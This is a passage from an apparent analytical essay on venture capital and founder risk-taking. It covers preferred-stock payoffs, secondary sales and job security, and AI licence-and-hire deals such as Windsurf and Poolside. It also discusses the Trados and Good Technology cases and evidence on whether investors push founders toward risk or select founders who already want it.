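Hall and Woodward calculated that a founder with a risk aversion of 2, who knew the exit would come the following year, would value a small extra claim on the company at between 9 and 22 cents for each dollar it would pay on average, because it would pay mostly when they were already rich. They also found that by the ninth year without an exit, such a founder would be better off taking an ordinary job, but a raise of at most $19,000 a year would be enough to keep them at the company. Modest amounts of cash can evidently change what a founder wants to do when most of their wealth is in shares they can't sell.

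Under the tax reform that Azevedo and colleagues studied, founders would pay tax on paper gains at each funding round and get the money back if the company later lost value. Their average payoff would fall by about a sixth, from $5.6 million to $4.7 million, but the share who received something would rise from 12% to 44%. In the model, a founder with a risk aversion of about 1 would prefer the reform because it lowers the risk of ending with nothing. This supports the fourth premise, that variance hurts founders, but only if real founders are about as risk-averse as the model assumes.

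An owner whose company has borrowed money usually has an incentive to gamble, because the lender bears part of any loss. *Entrepreneurial Finance and Nondiversifiable Risk* shows theoretically that the owner's dislike of risk can outweigh this incentive when most of their wealth is in the company. The result applies to debt, but it casts doubt on the older view that founders with common stock will naturally gamble at their investors' expense.

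Salary can have opposite effects on the decision to start a company and the later decision to take a gamble with it. Higher pay after the first product makes starting a company more attractive, and savings from that pay make later gambles easier to bear. But future pay depends on the company surviving and the founder keeping the job. A founder who earns $240,000 a year at a steady business, and could earn $150,000 elsewhere, has another reason to refuse a plan that would probably close the business. The pay that persuades cautious people to become founders may therefore make them more likely to disagree with their investors later.

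## How share terms and side benefits bring founders to accept risk

Investors who want a founder to turn down a $50 million offer can overrule the founder, reduce the founder's payout from the sale, or offer the founder something in return for continuing. Scholars disagree about whether investors mainly use this influence to limit founders' risk-taking or encourage it.

### Restraint or persuasion

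William Sahlman described venture investors as monitors in 1990, and Ronald Gilson brought the idea to legal scholars in 2003. In this model, as Broughman and Wansley explain, investors have two worries. Founders know more than they do about the company's prospects, and founders may spend the investment on perks or stop working hard. Investors therefore invest in stages, let founders earn mainly through their shares, sit on the board and replace founders who do badly. Sahlman thought preferred stock also helped investors select good founders, because only confident ones would let investors recover their money first.

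Sahlman and Gilson also worried that the option-like payoff of common stock would tempt founders to gamble, and they expected an active board to restrain them. Broughman and Wansley think the founder is usually the cautious one. Gilson had said in a footnote that founders are probably risk-averse, but that point played little part in the monitor model. In Broughman and Wansley's account, the option-like shares are useful to investors because they make a gamble more attractive to a founder who would otherwise avoid it.

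Both accounts predict preferred stock and staged financing, so the contracts can't show which is right. Changes in control are better evidence, because investors have given up some of the tools a monitor would need. Between 2002 and 2017, the share of startups with investor-controlled boards after a Series A round fell from 37.3% to 10.1%. The average stake outside investors bought in that round fell from 46% in 2002 to 30% in 2019. Among startups that first raised venture money between 2004 and 2014, about 15% replaced their founder with an outside chief executive within four years. A study from the mid-1990s had found that 40% of founder-CEOs lost the job within forty months. More founders also keep extra votes when their company goes public, and some investors take no board seat, as at the crypto exchange FTX.

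Competition for the best startups probably explains part of this. But Josh Lerner and Ramana Nanda have asked why investors don't instead pay more for their shares and keep control. Broughman and Wansley answer that a higher price leaves the founder with more risky shares, which a cautious founder values at much less than their expected value. Early cash or a secure job can be worth more to the founder at the same cost to investors.

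Weaker control also makes it harder for investors to force founders to gamble. If investors control only a tenth of boards after Series A, most founders at that stage can choose the safer plan. Investors can still refuse to join the next round, but the argument's fifth premise, that their preference prevails over the founder's, depends largely on investors persuading founders.

### How preferred stock reverses the founder's choice

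Broughman and Wansley show how persuasion could work with an example of a company that can follow a cautious plan or a bold one. The cautious plan leaves the company worth $33 million on average, and the bold plan leaves it worth $50 million. The company raises $10 million in a Series A and another $10 million in a Series B. The founder picks a plan after the Series A. Good or bad news, equally likely, arrives before the Series B and again before the exit.

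The cautious company ends up worth $12 million or $25 million if the first news is bad, and $20 million or $75 million if it is good. The bold company is worth nothing if the second news is bad. Otherwise, it is worth $50 million if the first news was bad and $150 million if the first news was good.

The founder has no other wealth and gets satisfaction of √x from x million dollars, which corresponds to a relative risk aversion of 0.5. Investors compete until they break even on average.

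If the investors buy common stock, the Series B investors need shares worth $10 million on average. After bad first news, a cautious company is worth $18.5 million on average, so they take 54% of it, while a bold company is worth $25 million, so they take 40%. After good news, they take 21% of a cautious company or 13% of a bold one. The founder and the Series A investor divide the rest in the same proportions under either plan, so we can compare the plans by the total left for the two of them.

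The table shows the amount they have to divide, in millions of dollars. With preferred stock, this is what remains after the investors recover their $20 million and the Series B investors take their share of the rest.

| First news, second news | Common stock, cautious plan | Common stock, bold plan | Preferred stock, cautious plan | Preferred stock, bold plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, bad | 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
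| Bad, good | 11.5 | 30 | 5 | 20 |
| Good, bad | 15.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good, good | 59.2 | 130 | 55 | 120 |
| Average | 23 | 40 | 15 | 35 |
| Average satisfaction | 4.35 | 4.21 | 2.41 | 3.85 |

With common stock, the founder prefers the cautious plan, by 4.35 to 4.21. It pays much less on average but always pays something.

The preferred stock in this example is participating, which means its holders first recover their investment and then also take their share of what is left. When the cautious company ends up worth $12 million or $20 million, the investors now take all of it. The cautious plan no longer protects the founder in the bad cases, and it pays less than the bold plan in the good ones, so even an extremely cautious founder would choose the bold plan.

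Investors foresee this and pay more for preferred stock. A Series A investor who buys common stock expects the cautious plan and needs 43.5% of the company in return for $10 million. An investor who buys preferred stock for the same amount expects the bold plan and needs only 14.3% of what remains after the liquidation preferences. With preferred stock, the founder's average payout rises from $13 million to $30 million. The founder's certainty equivalent, the guaranteed sum they would accept in place of the uncertain payout, rises from about $10.7 million to $12.7 million, so the founder is better off even after accounting for the added risk.

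### When the liquidation preference has less effect

Most venture investors hold convertible preferred stock, which one study cited by Broughman and Wansley found in 79.8% of 213 venture investments. When a company is sold, these investors must choose between recovering their investment and taking their share of the sale price. Participation rights, which let investors do both, have become less common since 2008.

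Convertible stock can discourage some gambles. If a fund has paid $10 million for a fifth of a company, a sale at $50 million leaves $40 million for the common shareholders. An even chance of a sale at $30 million or $70 million would leave them $20 million or $56 million, an average of $38 million. The gamble lowers their average because they receive every extra dollar of the sale price between $10 million and $50 million, but only 80 cents of each dollar above that. At low sale prices, convertible stock can encourage gambles instead. A certain sale at $10 million leaves the common shareholders nothing, while an even chance of zero or $20 million leaves them $5 million on average.

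Broughman and Wansley think this difference matters little in practice, because most startups never sell for enough to leave their founders anything, and the two kinds of stock pay the same after a very large success. In their example, the founder would also choose the bold plan with convertible stock, because neither $12 million nor $20 million is enough to leave the founder anything.

A liquidation preference has less influence on a founder who already has a good offer. Suppose investors had put $45 million into the startup with the $50 million offer and owned 60% of it. A sale would leave $5 million for the common shareholders, and a founder with 20% of the company would get half of that. With $0.5 million of savings and a risk aversion of 1, the founder would still prefer this $2.5 million to a 5% chance of $400 million, which is worth only $0.2 million to them. The preference would have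 to take nearly the whole sale price before this founder would choose to gamble.

### What the founder's gain depends on

In Broughman and Wansley's example, the founder benefits from selling preferred stock because it makes their promise to pursue the bold plan believable. If the founder could commit to that plan and sell common stock instead, the deal would be worth even more to them, about $13.4 million. But after selling common stock at a price that assumed the bold plan, the founder would have reason to switch to the cautious one, and investors would lose money if that happened. Preferred stock removes the reason to switch but exposes the founder to more risk.

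The result also depends on the bold plan being much better on average. If its two successes were worth $33 million and $99 million, both plans would average $33 million. Preferred stock would still lead the founder to choose the bold plan, but the deal would be worth only about $4.5 million to them, less than half of what they would get with common stock. The founder is better off only if the bold plan averages more than about $46 million. If it averages between $33 million and $46 million, shareholders as a group gain but the founder loses.

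A founder who understood this could ask investors to buy common stock. Broughman and Wansley expect investors to insist on preferred stock anyway, and they expect the most cautious founders to turn down venture money. Turning it down helps protect those founders, but not the ones who realize how cautious they are only after signing.

The founder gets all of the gain from the bold plan because investors compete. A Series A investor with no rivals might demand more than 14.3% of what remains after the preferences. If it took about 28%, the founder would be no better off than with common stock at a competitive price.

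The founder's savings and attitude to risk matter at least as much. A founder with the same risk aversion of 0.5 but $100,000 in savings would choose the bold plan even if investors held common stock, because they would still have their savings if the startup failed. A founder with $500,000 in savings and a risk aversion of 1 would choose the cautious plan under common stock and value that deal at about $9 million. Under preferred stock, they would choose the bold plan and value the deal at only $4.1 million. For a founder with $500,000 in savings, preferred stock both changes the plan and makes them better off only if their risk aversion is between about 0.55 and 0.7.

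The example shows that founders can gain when share terms push them into a gamble, but not that this is likely. At the levels of risk aversion economists usually assume, the founder is worse off taking the gamble unless the investors offer something more.

### Early cash, job security and soft landings

Broughman and Wansley believe that investors do offer more, through unwritten promises of early cash, job security and a soft landing.

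In the example, investors might buy $2 million of the founder's shares at the Series B if the first news is good. At a fair price, the sale leaves the founder's average payout at $30 million but cuts the chance of getting nothing from 50% to 25%. The deal's value to the founder rises from $12.7 million to $15.2 million. For the founder with $0.5 million in savings and a risk aversion of 1, it rises from $4.1 million to about $6.4 million, still below the $9 million that common stock would give them. An early sale of about $9 million, or 18% of their shares at that point, would make up the difference.

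A secondary sale can also settle a disagreement about an acquisition offer. The founder who would get $10 million from the $50 million acquisition would be just as happy to carry on if an investor paid $8.4 million for 42% of their shares. If the chance of success is 5%, that price is fair to the investor because it equals the average value of those shares. If the chance were only 2.5%, no fair price would persuade the founder, because their entire stake would be worth $10 million on average, the same amount the acquisition would pay. Founders and investors can therefore strike this bargain when the gamble is good for shareholders as a group, but not when it merely adds variance. But investors who can block the acquisition don't need to pay the founder anything.

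Founders usually need their investors' help to sell shares. Many startups have a right to buy any shares that a holder wants to sell, and investors often know the other possible buyers. Investors can therefore reserve the opportunity to sell for founders who have pursued the strategy the investors wanted. A partner at a Silicon Valley law firm said in 2021 that half of Series A and B deals included some sale of founders' shares. CB Insights gives a much lower figure, that 1.1% of venture-backed companies have held a secondary round, but this may leave out small sales within ordinary funding rounds. The lawyer's figure may be too high, because it was given during a boom and the lawyer may see unusually successful companies.

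Founders who sell shares early gain less from working hard. They may also want to sell because they know the company is worth less than investors think. WeWork's co-founder Adam Neumann took out at least $700 million through share sales and loans before the company abandoned its planned stock-market listing.

Job security instead protects the founder's salary and enjoyment of running the company. In the example, a monitoring investor can raise a struggling company's value by 10%, but the founder then loses personal benefits worth $2 million. Counting those benefits, the founder values the monitor's deal at $14.70 million and the friendlier investor's at $14.74 million. Broughman and Wansley chose the numbers to make the two values close. If investors could improve the company by more than 10%, the founder would do better to accept the risk of losing the job. Research suggests that replacing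 a founder can improve a startup's results.

Contracts can't easily guarantee these benefits, so founders rely on the investor's reputation. Founders Fund, led by Peter Thiel, has promised never to remove a founder. When the venture firm Benchmark sued Uber's co-founder Travis Kalanick in 2017, another founder said he wouldn't take Benchmark's money. A firm that hopes to back many more founders therefore has some reason to keep its promises, but less if founders rarely hear how it treated others.

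If the company fails, investors can help the founder find a job, back their next startup or arrange an acquihire, in which a larger company buys the startup mainly to employ its people. Such help can be valuable even when the sums are small. For the founder with a risk aversion of 1, a promise of $1 million if their shares turned out to be worthless would raise the value of the deal to them from $4.1 million to $7.5 million, at an average cost of only $0.5 million to whoever paid it. Help after a failure is a limited form of the insurance that Hall and Woodward thought investors would refuse to give, and because it is vague, it may help preserve the founder's incentive to work.

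### AI companies that license their technology and lose their founders

Since 2024, large technology companies have given some AI founders a much more generous exit. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) describes deals in which a buyer hires a startup's best people and licenses its technology without buying the company. Such a deal is quicker than a purchase and avoids the review that competition authorities give to large mergers.

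In an acquihire, the buyer pays for the shares, so all shareholders have a claim on the price. In a licensing-and-hiring deal, the buyer pays the people it hires partly through their new jobs. The licence fee goes to the startup, and Hutchinson thinks the fee is mainly meant to stop investors from suing directors who let the key people leave.

The money has reached founders, staff and investors in very different ways. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) is the source for the Nvidia deal in the last row.

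| Deal | Founders or chief executive | Other staff | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection and Microsoft, March 2024 | Co-founder Mustafa Suleyman joined Microsoft | Microsoft hired almost all of them | Reportedly 1.1 to 1.5 times their money |
| Adept and Amazon, June 2024 | Co-founders joined Amazon | Amazon hired much of the core engineering team | Their money back |
| Character.AI and Google, August 2024 | Noam Shazeer joined Google | Google hired several key employees | Reportedly 2.5 times their money |
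| Enfabrica and Nvidia, September 2025 | Chief executive joined Nvidia | Those left behind got part of the licence fee | Part of the licence fee |
| Poolside and Nvidia, August 2026 | All three founders stayed | Nvidia offered jobs to 109 people | $6 billion due by the end of 2027 |

The reported returns are uncertain. At the reported multiples, Inflection's investors would have received about $1.77 billion, but Microsoft paid about $650 million. The rest would have had to come from elsewhere, such as money Inflection had raised but not spent. Hutchinson also considers the returns to Character.AI's investors unclear, despite the estimate that they received 2.5 times their investment.

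Early investors tend to do better than late ones, who bought at higher prices and hoped for a much larger exit. Hutchinson quotes an estimate that Inflection's Series A investors earned 25% a year and its Series B investors 14%. Inflection's backers had talked of a company worth more than $1 trillion. But a modest multiple can be a good annual return if it comes quickly, and a fund that gets its money back early enough may be able to reinvest it.

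These deals make founders less likely to end up with nothing. Adept's investors only recovered their money, so an ordinary sale at that price would have left common shareholders with little. Its co-founders still got jobs at Amazon. If other AI founders expect similar treatment, they have less to fear from a risky plan. But these jobs depend on the buyer needing talent, and investors don't promise them.

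The deals can also let founders leave a gamble that their investors would prefer to continue. An investor who can veto a sale of the company usually can't stop its founders from going to work for Google. Hutchinson notes that the standard veto doesn't cover a transaction that isn't formally an acquisition. This weakens the claim that investors' wishes prevail, at least for the few founders whom the largest companies want to hire.

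Investors may respond by asking for stronger terms, such as a right to seek other bidders, a broader veto, a share of the founders' future income or a liquidation preference of twice their investment. A larger preference would leave founders even less from a modest exit, which would give them more reason to gamble. It would not apply to the salary and shares a founder receives from a new employer.

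Such a deal can badly divide a company, as happened at Windsurf, which made AI coding software. OpenAI had offered $3 billion for Windsurf, but its exclusive right to negotiate expired in July 2025. Google then paid about $2.4 billion to license the technology and hire a small group that included both founders, according to Bloomberg's *Google Is Said to Pay $2.4 Billion for Windsurf Assets, Talent* (2025). Garfinkle (2025), in *The Windsurf and Scale deals underscore a fragile reality for startup employees*, reported that the deal excluded about 250 employees.

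Walker (2025) reported in *Did Windsurf Employees Get Screwed by the Google Deal* that the licence fee went to shareholders as a dividend. Employees normally earn their shares over several years, with none in the first, and most of Windsurf's staff had not yet completed a year. Early reports suggested that many would get nothing. Carta's *Windsurf Vested Employees Will Be Paid Out After All* later reported that employees who had already earned shares would be paid, but what would happen to the others remained unclear.

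Days later, the AI company Cognition agreed to buy what was left of Windsurf. According to Maginative's *Cognition Acquires Windsurf After Google's Talent Raid Left it Gutted*, Cognition waived the one-year wait, let staff earn their shares sooner and said that every employee would share in the proceeds. The staff did better only because a second buyer appeared.

Meta bought 49% of Scale AI's shares for about $14 billion and hired its founder and chief executive, Alex Wang. Garfinkle reports that Scale laid off about 200 people the following month. Investors and staff with shares had a claim on Meta's money, but Wang's departure left the remaining employees with a less certain future.

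Poolside's founders are staying, and Nvidia is investing another $1 billion in the company at a pre-money valuation of $12 billion. Nvidia had earlier paid the chip company Groq $20 billion for its technology and hired its top engineers. Investors valued what remained of Groq at $3.5 billion in August 2026, so owning shares after such a deal is very different from owning them before it.

These cases don't show what an ordinary AI founder can expect. Most AI acquisitions are talent deals with undisclosed prices (Tunguz, 2026, *The AI Acqui-Hire Wave*). The publicised deals involve researchers whom several of the world's richest companies wanted, and many founders of failed startups receive no such offer.

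### Shareholders outside the bargain

Employees often hold much of their savings in company shares but seldom have a say in strategy. A founder can arrange a secondary sale in a board meeting without telling them. Luce (2024), in *Why have venture capitalists become so founder-friendly?*, notes that angel investors, who back startups early, can at least spread their money over several companies. Employees have fewer ways to reduce their risk.

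Courts in Delaware, where many American startups are incorporated, have examined two exits in which these other shareholders said the board had sacrificed their interests. At Trados, a translation software company, the investors wanted less risk. The company had just made a record quarterly profit of $1.1 million, and its chief executive wanted $4 million to expand into a new market. The investors on the board saw little chance of a huge success and preferred to sell, partly to spend their time on more promising companies.

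Trados found a buyer at $60 million, when its investors had liquidation preferences of $57.9 million. That would have left $2.1 million for the common shareholders, and the investors needed some of those shareholders' votes. The board therefore approved a plan that paid $7.8 million to three managers, including the founder, Jochen Hummel, before any shareholder was paid. The investors received the other $52.2 million, and the common shareholders received nothing for their shares. When Hummel seemed to hesitate, the board raised his part of the managers' payment from 12% to 14%.

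In 2013, the judge, Vice Chancellor Laster, found that the board had treated the common shareholders unfairly in arranging the sale. But he upheld the price as fair, because Trados had no realistic chance of growing enough to leave them anything. The investors' interest in large winners had led them to end this company's risks rather than increase them, and they used a side payment to get the founder to agree.

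Good Technology, which made security software for mobile devices, received an offer of $825 million in March 2015, but its board expected a stock-market listing to value it at $1 billion or more. After a disappointing quarter, the company postponed the listing. One director wanted to sell quickly because cash was running short and debts were coming due. A director from the venture firm Oak said he wouldn't accept less than $1.5 billion, and the chief executive, whose stock options would pay only after a high-priced exit, agreed with him.

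The listing never happened, and BlackBerry bought the company that September for $425 million. Common shareholders received $40 million of this and sued. They claimed that the investors had held out partly because a smaller exit would earn them no carried interest. This kind of incentive can make a GP prefer a gamble when its fund is short of a profit. Laster found enough evidence in 2017 to let the case continue, and the parties settled for $52 million without a ruling on whether the claim was true. The case is good evidence that investors sometimes favour risk over a certain sale, but the chief executive wanted the same gamble without being persuaded.

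Under the Trados ruling, directors must put common shareholders first. The law professors William Bratton and Michael Wachter objected that this could encourage gambling. If a company is worth less than its liquidation preferences, common shareholders have nothing to lose by holding out for an unlikely success, even when a sale would be better for shareholders as a whole. Leo Strine, a former Delaware judge, replied that no court had required a board to gamble in this way. The Good Technology case suggests that the same duty can restrain investors when common shareholders would do better from a sale.

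Either way, the duty has little effect on decisions made long before an exit. Delaware courts generally leave business strategy to directors, so they rarely review a startup's choice to expand too fast or launch an unfinished product. Usually only the investors and founders know who pushed for the gamble, and neither group has much reason to sue.

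## Do investors cause the risk-taking or pick founders who want it?

A venture investor on Good Technology's board held out for $1.5 billion, and the company's chief executive agreed without having to be persuaded to gamble. If most venture-backed founders are as willing to take risks, investors may do little to change their plans.

Either pressure or selection could explain why venture-backed startups take big risks. Pressure means that investors push founders to gamble when they would choose a safer plan with other funding. Selection means that investors back founders who already prefer the gamble and would take it with anyone's money. People outside the company face much the same danger either way. The difference matters a lot to founders, because a founder who already wanted to gamble has lost nothing by their own standards, unless they misjudged the odds.

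### Why comparing companies doesn't settle it

Suppose 80% of startups with a bold plan fail, and 40% of those with a cautious plan do. In one world, all founders are naturally cautious, and investors push the ones they fund into the bold plan. In another, half of all founders are bold, and investors fund all of them and no one else. In both worlds, 80% of venture-backed startups fail and 40% of the others do. The failure rates would differ only if the venture-backed founders got their money elsewhere, in which case their rate would fall to 40% in the first world and stay at 80% in the second.

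Researchers often match each venture-backed company with an unfunded one of the same age, size and industry, but those traits don't show how much risk the founder wanted. The investor may also have seen something in the company that outsiders can't see, according to Tuck School of Business' *Flying High*. Broughman and Wansley cite earlier research finding that only 0.11% of American companies founded between 1981 and 2005 raised venture capital, which leaves plenty of room for such selection.

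In *The Impact of Venture Capital Monitoring*, Bernstein, Giroud and Townsend describe two experiments that would separate investors' influence on companies from their choice of companies. One would give venture money to some companies at random. The other would let investors choose companies, then randomly vary how involved those investors became.

Even the first experiment wouldn't isolate the effect of fund structure, because venture money comes with advice and a reputation as well as a ten-year deadline and a GP who earns carried interest. A better test would give similar founders the same sum from funds that differed only in their length or the GP's pay. It would record which plan each founder chose, then count failures as well as very large successes, because either a riskier plan or a better one could produce more successes.

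### What failure rates show

*On the Life Cycle Dynamics of Venture-Capital- and Non-Venture-Capital-Financed Firms* (Puri and Zarutskie, 2012) uses 25 years of data to compare venture-backed companies with matched companies that had no venture funding. The venture-backed companies were less likely to fail, mainly because fewer of them failed in the first years after receiving the money. They also grew larger, whether they eventually succeeded or failed, but were no more profitable at exit.

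This counts against the simple claim that pressure from investors makes failure more likely. But a company with two years of cash can survive two years of bad results, so a low early failure rate may only mean that the money delayed some failures. The venture-backed companies that failed were also larger, so each failure may have cost more.

Kerr and colleagues found evidence of the opposite, since a larger share of the venture-backed companies than of the others had closed by 2007. They followed companies for at least ten years after funding, long enough for delayed failures to show up. The two studies may also differ in how they count companies that are absorbed by their buyers.

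Puri and Zarutskie measure how often companies fail and how large and profitable they become on average. Failure rates reflect only the downside of variance, and a matched comparison can't show whether investors push founders to take risks or pick founders who already want to.

### What investors change after they invest

Bernstein and colleagues approximated their second experiment by studying new airline routes. Anesta, a biopharmaceutical company in Salt Lake City, had an investor near Boston. The quickest route between them was a flight with a stop in Chicago until Delta introduced a direct flight in 1988. The investor had already chosen Anesta by then, so the original choice could not explain any later change in the company's results.

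The researchers found 1,131 pairs of companies and lead investors whose round trip became shorter between 1977 and 2006, by an average of 126 minutes. They compared these pairs with others whose journey had not changed, and allowed for booms in either city. A shorter journey led to 3.1% more patents and 5.8% more citations per patent. The chance of going public in a given year rose by about one percentage point, and the chance of either going public or being bought for more than $25 million rose by 1.4 points.

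Airlines might add a route because the local economy is growing, and that growth, rather than the route, could help startups. But the results held for routes that airlines opened after a merger or when they set up a new hub. The results came mainly from lead investors, who do most of the work with a company. In a survey of 306 venture investors, 86% agreed that direct flights increase the time investors spend at their companies. The survey is the only direct evidence that the flights changed investors' behaviour, and just 14.5% of the people contacted replied.

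This is strong evidence that investors affect the companies they have already chosen, but it measures average performance, so it doesn't show whether investors increase or reduce risk. Suppose that of 100 startups, 20 succeed, 40 survive as modest businesses and 40 fail. If investors' visits turn one failing company into a success, there are 21 successes and 39 failures. If the visits instead push ten modest businesses to take a gamble, and one succeeds while nine fail, there are also 21 successes, but 49 failures.

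Tian and Wang (2014), in *Tolerance for Failure and Corporate Innovation*, looked at how long investors keep paying for companies that are doing badly. Their 2010 version describes an investor who revises an estimate of a company's value after each report on its progress:

estimated value = μ + (nk / (1 + nk)) × s.

Here μ is the value of an average company, n is the number of reports so far, s is how much better or worse than average the reports suggest this company is, and k is how strongly the investor reacts to news. Suppose an average company is worth $10 million and the reports suggest this one is worth $30 million less. An investor with a k of 0.4 stops funding it after the second report, when its estimated value falls below zero, while an investor with a k of 0.12 continues until the fifth.

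Tian and Wang rated a venture firm as more tolerant of failure the longer, on average, it had kept investing in companies it eventually wrote off. Among startups that went public, those with more tolerant investors had produced more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

Selection alone probably doesn't explain the link between patient investors and inventive startups. The link remained when the researchers compared investments by the same venture firm at different times, and it was strongest where failure was most likely, as in drug development and among companies founded in recessions. If patient investors were only picking startups with better prospects, the link would have been strongest where good prospects most easily turn into results.

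The study includes only companies that reached the stock market, so it measures neither variance nor average performance. Patient investors might have funded many more failures, which would be missing from the results. Tian and Wang also distinguish tolerance for failure, which is how an investor reacts to bad news, from a taste for risk before investing, and they assume that venture investors differ little in their taste for risk. Their finding that some investors let founders keep trying does not show that investors push cautious founders to gamble.

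### What happens when investors replace the founder

Replacing a founder is the most direct way for investors to get their way. In *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, Ewens and Marx (2017) studied 11,929 venture-backed companies founded between 1995 and 2008, of which about 15% replaced at least one founder. Those companies were less likely to exit, but this could be because investors tend to replace founders when a company is already in trouble.

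To get around this, Ewens and Marx used changes in the law on non-compete agreements, which stop people from leaving to join a rival. Fourteen states made these agreements easier or harder to enforce at various times. When enforcement weakened, startups could more easily hire experienced executives, and they replaced more founders. The replacements resulting from these changes made a stock-market listing or an attractive sale more likely. The benefit was greater when the founder held a top job, and when the founder left the company altogether.

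Non-compete laws also affect how easily a startup can hire engineers or lose them to a rival, so the change in exits may not come entirely from replacing founders. If the result is right, investors can improve a company by overruling its founder. But the study again counts good exits, which doesn't directly measure variance, and a new chief executive might have raised that count by being more careful.

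In *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder‐CEOs* (2015), a study of 4,172 Danish startups, companies that replaced their founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors among them grew considerably faster. A riskier strategy would produce this pattern, but the spread could also come from which companies change leaders. The researchers expected the worst and best performers to be more likely to replace their founders, because of mismatches between a founder's ability and the quality of the business. Almost none of these companies had venture money, so venture funding isn't necessary to explain a wider spread of results after a change of leader.

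Investors may also change a company's leadership more than its business. Ewens and Marx cite research by Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg that found little change in the business plans of venture-backed startups that went public. This is some evidence against the idea that investors pressure founders to take more risk, although a company can keep its original idea and still spend on it three times as fast.

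### Founders who already want the gamble

Gompers, Gornall and colleagues (2016) surveyed 885 venture investors at 681 firms for *How Do Venture Capitalists Make Decisions?*, and found that they rated choosing companies as a more important source of value than anything they did after investing. The investors also cared more about the management team than about the product or technology. Investors are poor at predicting which companies will succeed, as Kerr and colleagues found, but it may be easier to tell whether a founder wants to build something enormous.

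Founders' early decisions provide some evidence that their ambition comes before venture capital. *Passive Versus Active Growth* (Catalini, Guzman and Stern, 2019) studied companies that had an "equity growth event", such as a sale or listing. Among those worth more than $100 million, 78% had made early choices that signalled a plan to grow, had raised venture capital, or both, compared with a little over half of those worth more than $10 million. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the founding choices that predicted venture funding also predicted exits without it, and most listings and acquisitions happened without venture capital.

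Companies that looked identical when they were founded still did much better with venture money. *Hidden in Plain Sight* treats its 600% estimate of the gain as an upper limit because investors can see differences that the data don't record. Neither study rules out that the pressure begins before investment, when founders make ambitious early choices in the hope of attracting investors.

Founders can favour a gamble because they dislike risk less than other people or because they overestimate their chances. In the example of the $50 million offer, a founder with a risk aversion of 0.5 would refuse if they thought the chance of success was 15% when it was really 5%. Moderate optimism and moderate tolerance of risk would together be enough for a founder to refuse, and an investor who saw the refusal couldn't tell whether optimism or tolerance of risk was the reason.

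Low risk aversion and optimism lead to very different conclusions about the founder's welfare. A founder who barely dislikes risk is right to refuse the $10 million. An optimist with a risk aversion of 1, who thinks the chance of success is 50%, gives up $10 million for something worth about $0.2 million to them. This founder is far worse off even though nobody pressed them to take the risk, so selection doesn't guarantee that founders gain from the risks they take.

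Hall and Woodward expected founders to be unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk, but didn't measure either trait. There is indirect evidence that risk deters some people from starting companies. Ewens, Nanda and Stanton found that when cheap computing let software founders reach a decent salary sooner, many more people with highly paid jobs started companies. Before then, founders were presumably people who minded the risk less or had less to lose, which means some selection happened before they met any investor.

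Founders can refuse venture money. Broughman and Wansley quote Josh Kopelman of the venture firm First Round Capital, who compared venture money to jet fuel and said that "some people don't want to build a jet". They accept that investors look for founders who tolerate risk, but think there are too few such founders and that many otherwise promising founders need persuading.

Investors offer founders benefits such as early cash and job security, which is some evidence that investors cause the risk-taking. If they could easily find talented founders who already wanted to take big risks, they wouldn't need to offer benefits to get them to agree. But investors might offer the same benefits only because other firms were bidding for the same founder, and even a founder who loves risk would like some cash.

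### When only one company can win

Founders and investors could also agree on taking risks because both believe that one company will take most of the market. A high-variance strategy would then be worthwhile however the fund was structured, and even a founder with no investors might choose one.

Suppose the leader in a market will be worth $1 billion and any follower $20 million. A cautious plan gives a startup a 2% chance of leading and a 98% chance of being a follower. A bold plan gives it a 30% chance of leading, a 30% chance of being a follower and a 40% chance of failing. The founder owns 20% of the company and has $0.5 million of other wealth. The table shows each plan's average value to shareholders and its value to a founder with a risk aversion of 1, first for this market and then for one in which followers are worth more.

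| Value of a follower | Plan | Average value of the company | Value to the founder |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | Cautious | $40 million | $4.4 million |
| $20 million | Bold | $306 million | $5.3 million |
| $100 million | Cautious | $118 million | $21 million |
| $100 million | Bold | $330 million | $8.7 million |

In the first market, where followers are worth little, the founder and a diversified investor both choose the bold plan. They disagree only in the second market, where coming second is good enough for the founder. A more cautious founder, with a risk aversion of 2, would prefer the cautious plan even in the first market, because it is worth about $4.1 million to them and the bold plan only about $0.7 million.

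The belief that a market will have a single winner can also be wrong. Lee and Kim found that the link between early expansion and failure was especially strong among platform companies, the businesses for which people most often make this argument. Founders may also have learned the belief from their investors, who have reason to spread it if it makes bold plans look sensible. In that case, the belief is a form of pressure that works through the founder's expectations rather than the contract.

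Venture funds may even help create such markets. If one company has $100 million to spend on selling below cost, a cautious competitor can expect to earn less, so its founder may have to gamble too, even without having taken venture money. Comparing venture-backed companies with others in the same market would then understate the effect of venture capital, because the funds would have changed how both groups behaved.

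To separate the effect of fund structure from investors' choice of founders, researchers would need to compare startups in the same market that have different kinds of owners. In the theoretical model in *Risky Business* (Norbäck, Persson and Tåg, 2024), venture-backed startups under some conditions prefer riskier but potentially more rewarding strategies than independent startups do, because temporary ownership and the investors' pay create "exit costs".

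A cost of this kind could favour risk. If arranging an exit costs $5 million, a company certain to be worth $50 million would bring its owner $45 million. An even chance of being worth $100 million or nothing would bring $47.5 million on average, because the owner pays for an exit only if the company succeeds. An owner who never intended to sell would be indifferent between the two.

### Tests that use changes in funds

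Some recent studies test the argument more directly by using changes in the funds themselves. *Does Fund Size Affect Private Equity Performance?* (Bhardwaj, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) uses gifts to private universities. When gifts increase a university's endowment, the university invests more with fund managers it already knows, so those managers raise larger funds for reasons unrelated to their skill. A 1% increase in fund size lowered the annual return to investors by 0.1 percentage points, and larger funds made larger deals, which did worse.

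In private equity, risk did not change as funds grew, partly because the extra deals used more debt. That is evidence against the idea that a bigger fund automatically takes bigger risks. But buying companies with borrowed money is common in private equity, and few startups could borrow on that scale. The finding also covers only the risk of the investments, so it doesn't show whether a founder wanted a safer plan.

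The evidence on fund age has the same limitation, since Haran Rosen and colleagues count how many startups reach an exit rather than how widely their values vary. Ando (2025), in *Dynamics of High‐Growth Young Firms and the Role of Venture Capitalists*, found that venture-backed companies expand their workforce and payroll much more than companies financed in other ways. In the model Ando built to explain this gap, companies start with different growth potential, so investors may not account for all of it. But faster growth doesn't show that venture-backed companies took more risk, because a company can also grow quickly on a safe plan.

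### How much of the fifth premise survives

The fifth premise is that contracts and control make the investors' preference prevail over the founders'. The part about investors' influence is right. Investors change the results of companies they have already chosen, and they can improve a company's chances by replacing its founder. They can also block a sale or refuse to fund the next round, and a founder who disagrees may have no good alternative.

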